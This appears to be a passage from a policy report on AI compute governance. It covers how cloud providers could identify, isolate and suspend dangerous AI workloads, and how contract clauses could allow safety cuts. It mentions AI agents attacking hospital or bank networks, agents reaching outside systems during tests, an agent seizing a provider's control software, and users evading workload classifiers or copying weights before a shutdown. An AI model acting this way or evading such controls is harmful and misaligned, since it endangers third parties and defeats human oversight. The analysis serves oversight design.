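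Financing can also change who holds the contract with the AI company. CoreWeave transferred part of a March 2025 contract with OpenAI to a company that borrows alongside it, according to a credit agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Lenders normally take security over a borrower's contracts, so after a default they might be able to sell this one to another provider. Anyone who wanted the machines OpenAI uses under the contract switched off would first have to find out which company held it.

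A safety cut could lead a lender to step in. If a provider suspended its largest customer and the customer stopped paying, the provider might miss a loan payment. The lender could then take over and restart the customer's machines to restore the income. To prevent this, lenders would have to agree in advance that a safety suspension is not a default and that anyone who takes over the contract must continue the suspension. Google would probably take over Fluidstack's lease on its existing terms, so a safety clause in the lease would bind Google too, but a separate promise from Fluidstack might not.

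Guarantors create a similar problem when smaller companies are cut off. Cloud providers sometimes require startups to find someone who will cover their payments, and some venture-capital firms offer to do it, according to Hindustan Times. If a provider cuts off a startup and the guarantor has to keep paying, the guarantor will want to use the GPUs or rent them out, and the provider may never have checked the guarantor's identity.

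A guaranteed buyer makes providers and lenders less afraid of losing a customer. Until 2032, Nvidia has to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If the deal covers capacity freed by a safety cut, CoreWeave could make the cut with less risk to its income, although Nvidia would probably put the chips back into use.

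### A dangerous user two contracts away

Suppose a provider with terms like AWS's rents 1,000 GPUs to an authorised reseller, which sublets 100 to each of ten startups. A hospital discovers that an AI agent is breaking into its network and traces the traffic to the provider. The agent belongs to one of the startups, but the provider sees only the reseller's account.

The provider would first tell the reseller, which must suspend the responsible startup as soon as it learns of the violation. The provider could also ask the reseller for information. AWS customers, for example, must provide material related to their content that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance. This is narrower than a right to audit, but a reseller that refused such a request would be in breach. If the startup had never accepted the provider's terms, the provider could not demand anything from it, including the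 records showing what the agent had done.

If the reseller did not act, the provider could suspend the startup alone, but only if it knew which 100 GPUs the startup was using. Without that information, it could suspend the reseller's whole account.

If such a suspension lasted three days, the reseller's customers would lose 72,000 GPU-hours. The nine innocent startups would lose 64,800 of them, worth $129,600 at $2 per GPU-hour, and their own users would lose service too. AWS accepts no liability for unavailability, so the startups would have to claim against the reseller, whose contract might also exclude liability. The reseller would have a strong reason to name the dangerous startup quickly, even if that broke a promise of confidentiality.

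The cut would be less precise if the agent belonged to a customer of the startup's finished AI service. The provider could stop the startup's 100 GPUs, but only the startup could close the attacker's account and leave the others running. If the startup had 5,000 customers, a cut by the provider would also cut off 4,999 innocent ones.

This assumes that the provider has broad powers over the reseller. Under terms like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, the provider would normally have to rely on its customer to find and stop the user.

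### How quickly can a customer buy elsewhere?

How long a cutoff delays a customer depends mostly on how much capacity the customer needs. A machine with eight GPUs would cost $36 an hour, or $864 a day, at the price of $4.50 per GPU-hour in SF Compute's example. A user with a copy of a finished model could restart it the same day if a machine was free and the user had already opened an account under another name. A cutoff by one provider might therefore delay a small dangerous project by only a few hours.

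Larger orders are much harder to replace. In 2025 a startup backed by Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. Even signed agreements may not deliver the capacity. Arcee, which develops open-source models, had secured capacity from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late.

The customer with 1,000 GPUs would also face a large upfront payment. If it signed at $2 per GPU-hour last year and prices have since risen by 60%, as they did for one-year contracts on Nvidia's H100, a new one-year contract would cost $28 million instead of $17.5 million. A provider that required 30% in advance would ask for $8.4 million before supplying any GPUs. If the old provider kept billing during the suspension, the customer might be paying for two clusters at once.

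The biggest developers have more money but need clusters that few companies can supply. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk in late March 2026 to negotiate for SpaceX's capacity, and the companies signed about five weeks later. The deal was fast, but it depended on a competitor having a large cluster available. Anthropic also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being.

Moving existing work also takes time. According to Mondaq's article on acquisitions, AI work may depend on a provider's own chip designs, networking and storage, and switching can require significant engineering. A model that runs on Google's TPUs would need changes to run well on Nvidia's GPUs.

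A developer can shorten this delay by using several suppliers before anyone cuts it off. SpaceX accounts for only about 18% of the value of the eight supply deals that Anthropic has described to investors. Stopping a particular Claude model would require every supplier able to run it to act, and most of them have no right to cut Anthropic off just because another supplier has.

The shortage therefore makes a cut effective mainly against large training runs and widely used services. It also makes mistakes more harmful, since a startup cut off in error may not find another provider. Better markets for computing capacity would help both innocent and dangerous customers replace what they lost. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* describe a platform that introduces organisations looking for GPUs to providers that have them. A company that had just lost its provider could use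 it.

### Resale bans, flow-down rules and shared refusal lists

Banning resale is the simplest remedy, and providers can do it without a new law. CoreWeave's terms for its ARENA service, for example, forbid customers from giving any third party access. But a ban makes it costlier to reserve too much capacity, and a startup facing bankruptcy might secretly let someone else use its account. The provider would then know less about who is using its capacity than if it had allowed the sale. A better rule would permit resale only where the provider identifies the buyer first, as AWS does in its marketplace for Reserved Instances.

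Mandatory flow-down would still allow resale but require every contract in the chain to include the same duty to suspend a dangerous user. It is weak on enforcement because a provider can normally sue only its own customer. If a company three contracts away breaches the duty, the provider may have no claim against it.

A contract can solve this by giving an outside company the right to enforce it. AWS's terms for Microsoft software already let Microsoft enforce them directly against AWS customers. A cloud provider could require resellers to give it the same right against their customers. This would help with a startup that refused to stop its agent, but a lawsuit would still be too slow during an attack. The provider would also need the startup's permission to switch off the startup's machines without waiting for the reseller.

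Neither remedy stops a user from going to another provider. Providers could try to prevent this by sharing a list of customers they have refused or cut off, but in the United States, competitors that agree not to deal with someone may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly refused to supply shops selling copied designs, although the manufacturers said they were protecting themselves from piracy. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that a ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety. Cloud providers therefore could not assume that a safety purpose would protect an agreement to refuse the same customers.

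Sharing facts is legally safer for providers than agreeing on a response. In the 1920s, cement manufacturers exchanged information about customers, partly to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1925 because the manufacturers had not agreed on how to treat those customers. A cloud provider could similarly report that it terminated an account on a certain date after an attack on a hospital, and let other providers decide for themselves. Most would probably refuse a customer with that record, particularly if other customers are waiting.

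A mistaken entry could therefore put a company out of business. US credit-reporting law lets people dispute errors in their files and generally gives the credit bureau 30 days to investigate, but it does not cover reports about companies. A fair list would need similar protections, including notice to the customer, a quick appeal to someone outside the provider that made the report, and an expiry date for each entry. Providers also compete with some of their customers, so the list should require evidence of a specific act rather than vague suspicion.

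Constitutional guarantees of due process bind only the government, so they would not apply to a private list. If the government ran the list, it would have to give customers a fair chance to respond. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the government had not given travellers on its no-fly list an adequate way to challenge their inclusion. A government list could bind every US provider, including those with weak security that would never join a voluntary scheme, but providers abroad could still accept the customers on it.

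## Making the cut when many users share the same machines

A provider that has the right to cut off a customer still has to find that customer's work among everyone else's. Cloud providers can usually shut down one customer's virtual machines within minutes and leave the rest of the data centre running. They have much less control when the danger comes from one user of an AI service, because thousands of people may be using the same chips at once and only the company that runs the service can tell them apart.

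### Four levels of sharing

Several users can share a single chip. NVIDIA lets operators split some of its GPUs into up to seven parts, each with its own path through the chip's memory, so one user's work can't disrupt another's. The H100 and the newer H200, B200 and GB200 support this, according to Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs*. An operator can therefore stop the work on one part and leave the others running.

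Users can also take turns on a whole chip or run several small jobs on it at once. Both methods rely on software, which separates users less thoroughly than splitting the chip does. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that splitting the chip isolates memory and faults in hardware.

Sharing a chip also makes it harder to see what each user is doing. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, its service for running containers (packages of software that can share a machine) doesn't report how busy each part of a split chip is. If users take turns on a chip, the service reports activity and memory use for the whole machine but not for each container. This matters little for a large training run, which needs thousands of whole chips, but a small dangerous model might fit on part of a single chip.

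On a shared server, each customer has a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The provider's software creates these machines and can stop any one of them. Some providers record how heavily each chip is used. On a bare-metal server, where the customer runs its own software, the provider may be able to cut only the network connection or the power.

In a cluster, large customers usually have separate servers but share the network, storage and cooling. The provider can measure the power each server draws and the traffic between servers, which gives some indication of the type of work. Heim and colleagues cited research in which software told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers sorted scientific computing jobs about as accurately, in some cases from power readings alone. These results are more encouraging than the warning in *Hardware-Level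 Governance of AI Compute* that power readings can't separate AI training from a climate simulation. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a customer could disguise its work if it accepted slower performance.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider is looking for a kind of job that makes up ten of the 1,000 large jobs it checks, and its software classifies both these and other jobs correctly 95% of the time. The software would flag nine or ten of the ten jobs and about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five out of six flags would be mistaken. Such a flag could justify asking the customer questions but not cutting it off.

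A company that offers an AI service uses a group of chips to run a model for many customers at once. The chips often process requests from different people together, so the cloud provider can't stop one person by switching off a particular chip. The provider sees only a busy cluster and a lot of internet traffic. The AI company can see each account and its requests, and can block one account without stopping any machines.

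### Where to cut

The table below compares six places where someone could cut off a dangerous user. The speeds are rough estimates and assume the operator has already identified the target.

| Where | Speed | Precision | Harm to others | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Seconds to block new logins; running work may need a separate stop | One customer, or one user with a separate account | Low, unless other people depend on the account | Stored data and models |
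| Job scheduler | Seconds | One job | Low | Saved files, and the contents of memory if the operator only suspends the job |
| Virtual machine | Seconds to minutes | One machine | Low | Usually the disks, depending on the customer's settings |
| Network link | Seconds to minutes | One customer, if its network is separate | Low, except for people using the customer's service | Everything, because the machines stay on |
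| Server | Seconds to minutes | Everyone on the server | High if customers share it | Most disks, but not the contents of memory |
| Building power | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Everyone in the building | Very high | Most disks, though a sudden stop can damage files |

Blocking an account may leave its existing jobs running, so the provider normally has to stop those as well. Google does both when it suspends a project.

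A job scheduler is a program that decides which jobs run on which servers. Slurm, a scheduler that many computing clusters use, can cancel a job, return it to the queue or suspend it to make room for more urgent work. By default, a cancelled job gets no extra time to finish, according to *Preemption* by SchedMD, Slurm's developer. A suspended job stays in the server's memory, where investigators may be able to examine it.

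These options can fail to stop a dangerous job because SchedMD designed them to free up machines. A job that returns to the queue can start again on other servers, and a suspended job resumes automatically when the urgent work finishes. Slurm also chooses which jobs to displace by priority, size or starting time, not by danger. An operator therefore has to cancel the dangerous job by name and prevent its owner from resubmitting it. On a bare-metal cluster, the customer normally runs the scheduler, so CoreWeave would probably need OpenAI's help to stop a single job.

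Interruptible capacity shows how quickly providers can stop virtual machines. AWS normally gives two minutes' warning, but if the customer has chosen hibernation, AWS begins it immediately. By default, Google gives no separate warning. It signals the machine to shut down, allows up to 30 seconds and then forces it off, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*. Customers can request an extra 120 seconds, though Google still labels that option a preview. Microsoft gives up to 30 seconds' warning to customers who sign up for alerts, according to its *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*.

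Providers give these warnings so that customers can save their work. A provider with the right to suspend service immediately should skip the warning when it cuts off a user for safety reasons, because a dangerous user could use the time to copy a model elsewhere. A model with 70 billion weights, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry 150 gigabytes in two minutes, enough to copy the whole model.

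The customer's settings can determine what survives. When AWS reclaims a Spot Instance, it terminates, stops or hibernates the machine, depending on what the customer chose earlier. Microsoft keeps the disks by default, but deletes them with the machine if the customer has chosen that. A customer who wanted to destroy evidence could choose deletion in advance and let the provider trigger it. Some machines have temporary local disks, and AWS advises Spot customers to copy important data from them to more permanent storage.

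Cutting the network connection stops an attack on an outsider and leaves the machines on, so it preserves memory as well as the disks. Providers already operate the firewalls that control traffic into and out of their data centres. But Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to communicate little with the internet, so a run could continue after the provider cut its outside connection. To stop the run through the network, the provider would have to cut the links between the customer's servers.

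Switching off a server is much less precise when customers share it. A server with eight chips, each split into seven parts, could have 56 users. Cutting the building's power makes sense only if the provider has lost control of its own software, for example because an AI agent has taken over the system that starts and stops machines.

### How many others lose service

Suppose a dangerous customer uses 4,096 chips at a site that has 220,000. The table below shows how much capacity other customers would lose under different cuts, and what that capacity would be worth at $2 per chip per hour.

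| What the provider shuts down | Chips stopped | Chips used by others | Target's share | Others' loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 eight-chip servers that only this customer uses | 4,096 | 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 4,096 eight-chip servers, with one of the customer's chips in each | 32,768 | 28,672 | 12.5% | $57,344 |
| One of four equal halls | 55,000 | 50,904 | 7.4% | $101,808 |
| The whole site | 220,000 | 215,904 | 1.9% | $431,808 |

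Shutting down the whole site would stop about 53 chips belonging to other customers for each one the provider meant to stop. In a day, the other customers would lose capacity worth $10.4 million, compared with about $197,000 for the dangerous customer. Microsoft's terms limit a suspension to the minimum necessary, so a shutdown this broad would be very hard to justify under them if any narrower one could work.

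The provider can avoid most of this harm by giving each large customer its own servers and recording which ones they are. Customers with large training runs usually want their own servers anyway. The second row is more likely to apply when a customer runs thousands of small, separate jobs. The provider should then stop that customer's virtual machines and leave the servers on.

A dedicated cluster is easy to isolate, but the customer may be using it to serve millions of people. If 200 of an AI company's 2 million users were committing fraud with its model, shutting down all 4,096 chips in its cluster would not affect other cloud customers, but it would cut off the company's 1,999,800 other users.

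### Training runs and live services

Developers regularly save the state of a training run in a file called a checkpoint, so they can resume after an interruption. If the customer with 4,096 chips saved one every three hours, a sudden stop would lose at most 12,288 chip-hours of work, worth $24,576, and on average half that. The customer would also lose the use of its machines while they were off, and this would soon cost more than the lost work.

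A short warning may not leave enough time to save a final checkpoint. Saving a 14-terabyte file to a storage system that accepts 100 gigabytes a second would take 140 seconds, longer than AWS's two-minute warning. A careful developer therefore saves regularly and practises recovering. AWS's *Initiate a Spot Instance interruption* describes a tool that lets customers interrupt their own machines to see how their software responds.

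Checkpoints make a mistaken cut less harmful, but they also help a developer resume a run that was stopped for good reason. A developer with a copy of the checkpoint at another provider could continue the run there. If the only copy is with the original provider, that provider would have to block access to it as well as stop the chips, but the contract may entitle the customer to retrieve its data.

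Stopping a live service can harm people immediately. If a hospital uses a model to help sort urgent cases, loading a checkpoint later will not make up for the hours it spent without the model. Public bodies that use AI to answer emergency calls or process benefit claims would have a similar problem. They need a way to work without the service anyway, because an ordinary technical fault could also stop it.

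The AI company has several alternatives to a full shutdown. If the danger comes from a few users, it can close their accounts. If it comes from a new model, it may be able to switch everyone to an older one. It could also keep hospitals and public bodies on a small, separate group of servers while it stops the rest, if the model is safe for them. The cloud provider usually can't do any of this, because it doesn't know which of the company's customers are hospitals. The AI company therefore needs to list its critical users and share emergency contacts with the provider before anything goes wrong.

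In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during tests or training, so some training jobs may need network isolation as urgently as live services do.

### An order of action

Providers generally try to keep their customers' machines running. When AWS detects a fault in an UltraServer (a group of closely linked machines) a customer has reserved, it notifies the customer but generally leaves the machines on to avoid disrupting the customer's work. This is reasonable for faulty hardware, but staff used to it might hesitate to shut machines down during an attack, so providers need a separate procedure for safety cuts.

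Suppose a bank reports that an AI agent is attacking its network from an internet address that belongs to the provider. The provider should first *confirm the target* by checking which customer was using that address at the time, and have a second employee review the result. The provider might still cut off the wrong customer if several share the address or if the address has since passed to someone else. In that case, the attack would continue afterward, and an innocent customer would probably complain.

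The next step is to *isolate the network*. The provider blocks the customer's traffic to the internet and to other customers but keeps its own connection to the machines. At the same time, it should send any notice the contract requires. Isolation comes before the more drastic steps because it can end the attack without destroying anything. It fails if the agent has another route, such as a second account or a private link to another data centre. In that case, the bank would still see the attack, or the provider's logs would show new connections.

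To *preserve evidence*, the provider saves its own logs, turns off any automatic deletion and copies the disks. It may be able to copy an encrypted disk without reading it, although some contracts could forbid even that. If possible, it also suspends the jobs so that their contents remain in memory. Missing disks or gaps in the logs show that some evidence has been lost. If the agent is still attacking the bank, the provider should stop the machines immediately, even if doing so destroys evidence.

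When the provider *stops the jobs*, it also has to disable anything that would restart them. For example, a Google customer can set up a group that maintains a fixed number of virtual machines. If Google stops one to reclaim the capacity, the group keeps trying to create a replacement, according to Google Cloud. The provider should disable such groups, clear the job queue and remove the account's permission to start machines. If a new machine with the same settings appears a few minutes later, the provider has missed something that restarts the jobs.

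The provider then has to *notify those affected*, including the bank, the customer and anyone else whose machines it stopped. If the customer runs a live service, it should warn hospitals and public bodies as soon as the provider isolates the network. Messages can fail to reach the right person because nobody checks the address or because the attacker controls the account, so telephone numbers recorded in advance are safer. The notification has failed if nobody confirms a message or if users complain about an outage before they are told about it.

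A status message isn't enough to *verify the stop*. If AWS fails to terminate a Spot Instance, the machine's records can still show the planned termination time after it has passed, so a reader might assume the machine had stopped. Physical measurements such as power draw are a useful check. A server draws considerably more power when working than when idle, so one that still draws full power is probably still running. Low power shows only that the work has stopped on that server. If the attack resumes from another provider's address, the agent or its user probably had a copy elsewhere.

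Finally, the provider has to *decide when and how to restore service*. It should agree with the customer on what must change first, and someone who did not order the cut should check that it has changed. The provider can then restore access to data, then machines with no internet connection, and finally full service. If the customer loads a checkpoint that contains the same dangerous model, the logs may show the agent trying to reach the bank again while the machines are still isolated.

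If the provider has only suspended the reservation, it also has to keep the chips available. When Microsoft stops a Spot customer's machine, it does not guarantee that the customer can get the capacity back. If a provider treated a suspended reservation the same way during a shortage, a customer it had cut off by mistake could return to find another company using its GPUs.

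## Writing a contract clause that allows safety cuts

No provider appears to have published a signed contract that lets it cut an AI company's capacity because a model is dangerous. Musk says SpaceX has such a right over Anthropic, but Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX has not filed the agreements. In the closest published proposal, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers add safety rules on AI development to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator, but they did not draft the wording.

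A drafter might start with this sentence: "The provider may suspend up to 30% of the capacity for up to 45 days if the customer's AI system presents a serious danger." The sentence leaves open what counts as a serious danger, who decides, who pays and what the provider may do with the chips.

Suppose an AI company accepts this sentence in a five-year contract worth $100 million a month. At $2 per GPU-hour, it is renting about 69,400 GPUs. A full suspension would stop about 20,800 of them. Those GPUs rent for $1 million a day, so after 45 days the two sides would be arguing over $45 million.

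### What triggers the right

The table below shows how five possible triggers can misfire.

| Trigger | Vagueness | Delay | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses a capability threshold | The parties may disagree about which test counts | The AI company can postpone the test | A provider could insist on a threshold that every good model will soon cross |
| A serious incident | "Serious" means little without figures | Someone has already suffered harm | A provider could blame the customer for a failure of its own security |
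| A regulator's notice | A notice could be a letter, a warning or a binding order | An investigation can take months | Officials may want to punish the company for something else |
| A failed audit | Missing paperwork and a dangerous model could both count as failure | The next audit may be months away | Whoever chooses the auditor may influence the result |
| The provider's own judgement | Almost anything could qualify | None | The provider may want the chips back, or a higher price |

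A capability threshold in the contract, such as a test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network, lets the provider act before anyone is hurt. But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. According to IBTimes UK, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times faster on benchmark tasks since October 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. A threshold that only an exceptional model could reach when the parties signed might cover every ordinary product two years later. The parties should therefore review the test regularly, and allow a cut only if the model passes it and lacks agreed safeguards.

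An incident is easier to prove. A drafter could borrow the AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face might fall below both, so the clause should also list smaller events, such as an agent breaking into another company's network.

If a regulator's notice can trigger a cut, the clause has to state how formal the notice must be. One workable compromise is to let an informal request justify a 72-hour pause and require a binding order for anything longer. If an audit can trigger a cut, the clause should list the failures that justify one and include refusing the audit among them.

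The provider's own judgement is the fastest trigger and the hardest to define, as Musk's phrase "harm humanity" shows. The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute* quotes him explaining his trust in Anthropic by writing that nobody there had "set off my evil detector", a test no judge could apply.

A drafter could also reverse the burden of proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would perform very large training runs only with a time-limited licence. An authority could stop a developer by declining to renew the licence, though the chips might always allow some basic, safe uses.

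A contract could do something similar without special chips. For example, it could require the AI company to get a new safety certificate every 90 days to use more than 70% of its capacity. Nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous, but a slow auditor could cost an innocent company $1 million a day. The old certificate should therefore remain valid if the company has supplied everything the auditor asked for.

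The same paper argues that a rule that applies to everyone gives whoever writes it little arbitrary power over any one company. Similarly, a provider that used the same triggers in all its large contracts would find it harder to single out a rival.

### What evidence the provider needs

A longer cut should require stronger evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. An inspector could ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of a computing cluster or impose a partial penalty.

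In the $100 million contract, a 72-hour pause might require only logs reviewed by two of the provider's employees. The provider should also be able to use outside information, such as a police warning. An automated flag should not be enough on its own, because most flags for a rare kind of job will be wrong. A 45-day suspension should require a written finding by someone independent that the danger is more likely real than not.

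The provider will rarely have all the evidence, because encryption and its own confidentiality promises keep it out of the customer's files, as Lu describes. The clause should therefore require the AI company to preserve its records and give them to an independent expert within, say, 24 hours. The provider should not see them, since it may be building a competing model. If the AI company withholds records, the expert should be free to assume they would have supported the provider.

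The expert should also report on the cause. If criminals took over the AI company's account through a weakness in the provider's own security, for example, the provider would still be right to stop the machines, but it would have a weak claim to the rent.

### Who decides

If the provider decides when to cut capacity, its commercial interests could bias the decision. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, competitors and customers all at once. A provider that owns shares in an AI company loses money if a cut damages the company, so it may act too late, while a provider that competes with the company may act too soon. SpaceX's prospectus stated that it was training its Grok-5 model at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. Suspending Anthropic's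 access there could free chips in the same data centre where SpaceX was training a rival model.

A provider could also cite safety to get a better price. Palihapitiya's "kingmaking move", in which SpaceX would use its right to exit the contract to raise Anthropic's rent, might work on several developers. SpaceX's deals with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI have similar exit rights, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

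The reply is that if the AI company doesn't know about the danger, or won't act, only the provider can stop the machines within minutes. An independent expert, even one on call at night, still has to read the logs, and an hour's delay could be serious if an AI agent is moving through a hospital's network.

This reply justifies letting the provider act first, but not letting it decide how long the cut lasts. The clause could allow the provider to suspend capacity for 72 hours on its own judgement if it states the trigger and its evidence in writing. The suspension would end after 72 hours unless an independent expert had confirmed it. A mistaken cut would then put $3 million of rent in dispute instead of $45 million. The provider could also keep its sales staff and model developers out of the decision, though a determined chief executive could still overrule the people making it.

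The AI company knows the most about its own models and can often stop one without touching anything else, but it also has the most to lose. At Anthropic, the founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz. A separate trust helps choose most of the directors, but he considers it a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The people who run the business could therefore make the final decision inside the company.

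The AI company should still be able to ask for a suspension, because it may be the first to discover a danger. But if a suspension reduced its rent, the company could claim a danger during a slump to save $1 million a day on chips it no longer wanted. The expert should have to confirm these requests too, and the company should promise not to rent replacement chips for the same work.

Construction contracts offer two models for using an independent expert. In *expert determination*, the parties ask a specialist to settle a technical question, such as whether a building meets its specification. English courts generally enforce the answer even if it is mistaken, as long as the expert answered the question the parties asked. In *adjudication*, the decision binds both sides immediately, but either can reopen the dispute in court later.

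Parties to most construction contracts in Britain have had a right to adjudication since 1998. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide. In 1999 the High Court enforced one of the first decisions, although the losing side complained that the procedure had been unfair. Parties now bring roughly 2,000 cases a year and usually seem to accept the result. This suggests large companies will obey a quick, provisional decision if courts reliably enforce it.

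Adjudication suits a safety cut better than a final determination, because an expert with only a few days may well be wrong. But 28 days would be too long, since the AI company would have lost $28 million worth of capacity by then. The expert would also lack the kind of settled standards that construction experts can rely on, because researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model.

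The parties would have to choose the experts before any dispute, and name several in case one is unavailable. Anthropic, for example, has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, and someone with that access could reach a decision faster than a newcomer. But an organisation that needs an AI company's permission to do its work might hesitate to anger it, so the cloud provider should have an equal say in choosing the experts.

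A regulator has more authority than a private expert and can bind other providers. But no US agency has this job, and a contract cannot create one. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would let the government intervene in narrowly defined circumstances, according to IBTimes UK. Until such a law passes, the clause could let a regulator extend a suspension, but it should also work without a regulator.

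In banking, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has given regulators this role since January 2025. It requires banks' contracts for important computing services to allow inspections by regulators. As a last resort, regulators can order a bank to stop using a critical provider's service until the provider has dealt with a risk. There is no well-known case of a regulator giving such an order, so its effect is uncertain.

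Regulators have more experience of keeping outsourced services running. They rarely take over a supplier's contract, but they can take over a failing bank and hold its suppliers to their contracts. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved their business to temporary banks and reminded suppliers that they had to keep working. Depositors regained access to their money within days. A safety clause could similarly require the provider to keep serving hospitals and emergency services while it cuts off other customers, if an expert considers this safe.

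### How much to cut, and how fast

A 30% limit on cuts means little unless the contract defines the capacity it applies to. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026) advises customers to check whether their machines are shared or dedicated, what limits apply to location and hardware, and whether the provider can substitute other equipment. A provider free to choose which GPUs to cut could take 20,800 from the middle of a linked cluster and make the other 48,600 much less useful.

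The clause also has to identify the dangerous work. If it specifies only a percentage, the AI company could stop harmless jobs on 20,800 GPUs and move the dangerous one to the remaining machines. The clause should require the company to name the jobs it has stopped and promise not to restart them elsewhere.

The limit could also be too low. If the dangerous work used 40% of the capacity, or about 27,800 GPUs, a 30% cut would stop only three-quarters of it. The expert, but not the provider, should therefore be able to raise the limit.

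Heim and colleagues also mentioned fines as a milder measure. A daily fine might suit an AI company that was late handing over its records, but it would not stop an attack.

The provider should be able to stop an attack without giving notice. If the danger is a training run with no outside connection, a day's notice would let the AI company save its work and object to an obvious mistake. The provider should block large transfers out of the cluster before giving notice, or the company could use that day to copy the model.

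### Who pays the $45 million

The table below shows who would bear the cost of the full suspension under three rules, not counting anything the provider earns by renting the idle GPUs to others.

| Payment rule | AI company bears | Provider bears | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company keeps paying | $45 million | Nothing | The AI company takes more care but may hide problems; the provider cuts too readily |
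| The rent stops | Nothing | $45 million | The AI company reports problems more willingly; the provider hesitates to cut |
| A third party holds the rent until the expert decides who was at fault | $45 million if it caused the danger; nothing if the provider was wrong; $22.5 million if neither was at fault | The rest | Both take care and keep good records, but they argue more about fault |

A shortage changes these incentives. Suppose rents have risen 60% since the parties signed, and the provider can rent the 20,800 GPUs to someone else for 45 days at the new price, earning $72 million. If the AI company stopped paying rent during the suspension, the provider would still earn $27 million more than without it, which would give it a reason to raise a false alarm. If the AI company had to keep paying, the provider would collect $117 million from the two customers for the same machines.

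The third rule is the fairest, but it can leave both sides short of cash while the expert works. Terms.Law, a legal website, suggests a simpler compromise for services that stop because of a legal order. The provider owes no credits for the interruption, but the lost time counts towards the customer's right to terminate, and the fees stop after a stated period. If that period were 15 days, the AI company would bear $15 million and the provider $30 million. This would give the provider a reason to resolve the problem quickly, but the split would not depend on who caused the problem.

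A suspension may cost the AI company more in lost revenue than in rent. At Anthropic's ratio of nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers, $45 million of capacity could bring in about $300 million. Some of that revenue might never return, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An AI company would therefore have a strong reason to fight a suspension even if its rent stopped.

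The provider could also pay for the right in advance. Interruptible electricity contracts work this way. A factory gets a lower rate or a monthly credit for agreeing to cut its consumption at short notice when the grid is under strain. If it doesn't cut back, it pays a penalty.

Many large electricity users in California had received the discount for years with few interruptions. During the state's power crisis in 2000 and 2001, utilities repeatedly called on them to cut their use. Many kept running and accepted the penalties, or asked to leave the programme, and in January 2001 the state's regulator suspended the penalties. An AI company might likewise accept a discount because it expected never to lose any capacity, then resist the first cut. The provider should therefore be able to make the cut itself instead of relying on the company to obey.

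A 2% discount on the example contract would save the AI company $2 million a month, or $120 million over five years. The company could pay the full rent through two 45-day suspensions and still be $30 million ahead. It might also find interruptions easier to plan for than it expects. Anthropic pledged in February to reduce its power use during peak demand, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

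Electricity is an easier case because a utility can point to a measured shortage of power and doesn't normally compete with the factory it is cutting off.

### What happens to the freed chips

The clause should bar the provider from using the suspended GPUs for its own models, so that a provider that competes with the customer has less to gain from a false alarm. The provider could still rent the GPUs to others, as long as it could take them back at short notice and the new customers accepted the same safety terms, including any flow-down duty.

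The rent from these customers should first reduce the disputed $45 million. If the provider earned $27 million, the parties would divide the remaining $18 million. If it earned more than $45 million, the extra could pay for the experts. The provider would never profit from a suspension, even when prices had risen.

A cut meant to slow AI development as a whole would need a different rule, because the chips would have to stay idle and would bring in no revenue to offset the $45 million.

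### Appeal and return

The expert could have 72 hours to confirm or end the provider's suspension. Either side should be able to challenge that decision before a panel of three other experts, who could have another seven days to review the evidence fully. The suspension would continue during the review only if the first expert had confirmed it. The clause should mostly limit courts to deciding later who owes how much money, although an AI company could still ask a judge for an urgent order if the provider ignored the expert.

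The suspension should end automatically after 45 days unless the expert renews it. Otherwise a provider could leave the machines off by not answering its messages. Capacity should return earlier if the AI company has fixed the problem and the expert has checked the repair.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the AI company may not find comparable terms elsewhere, so the provider also has to return equivalent GPUs, linked in the same way. A charge for late return would help, but it must exceed what the provider could earn by keeping the new customers. At rents 60% above the contract price, the 20,800 GPUs would bring in $1.6 million a day, so a charge of $1 million would not be enough.

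Some providers might offer to extend the contract by 45 days instead of refunding rent. This would usually be a poor exchange for the AI company. Mondaq notes that GPU contracts can be relatively short because the chips become obsolete. If the market price had fallen by half after five years, the extra 45 days would be worth only $22.5 million. The AI company should be able to choose the refund.

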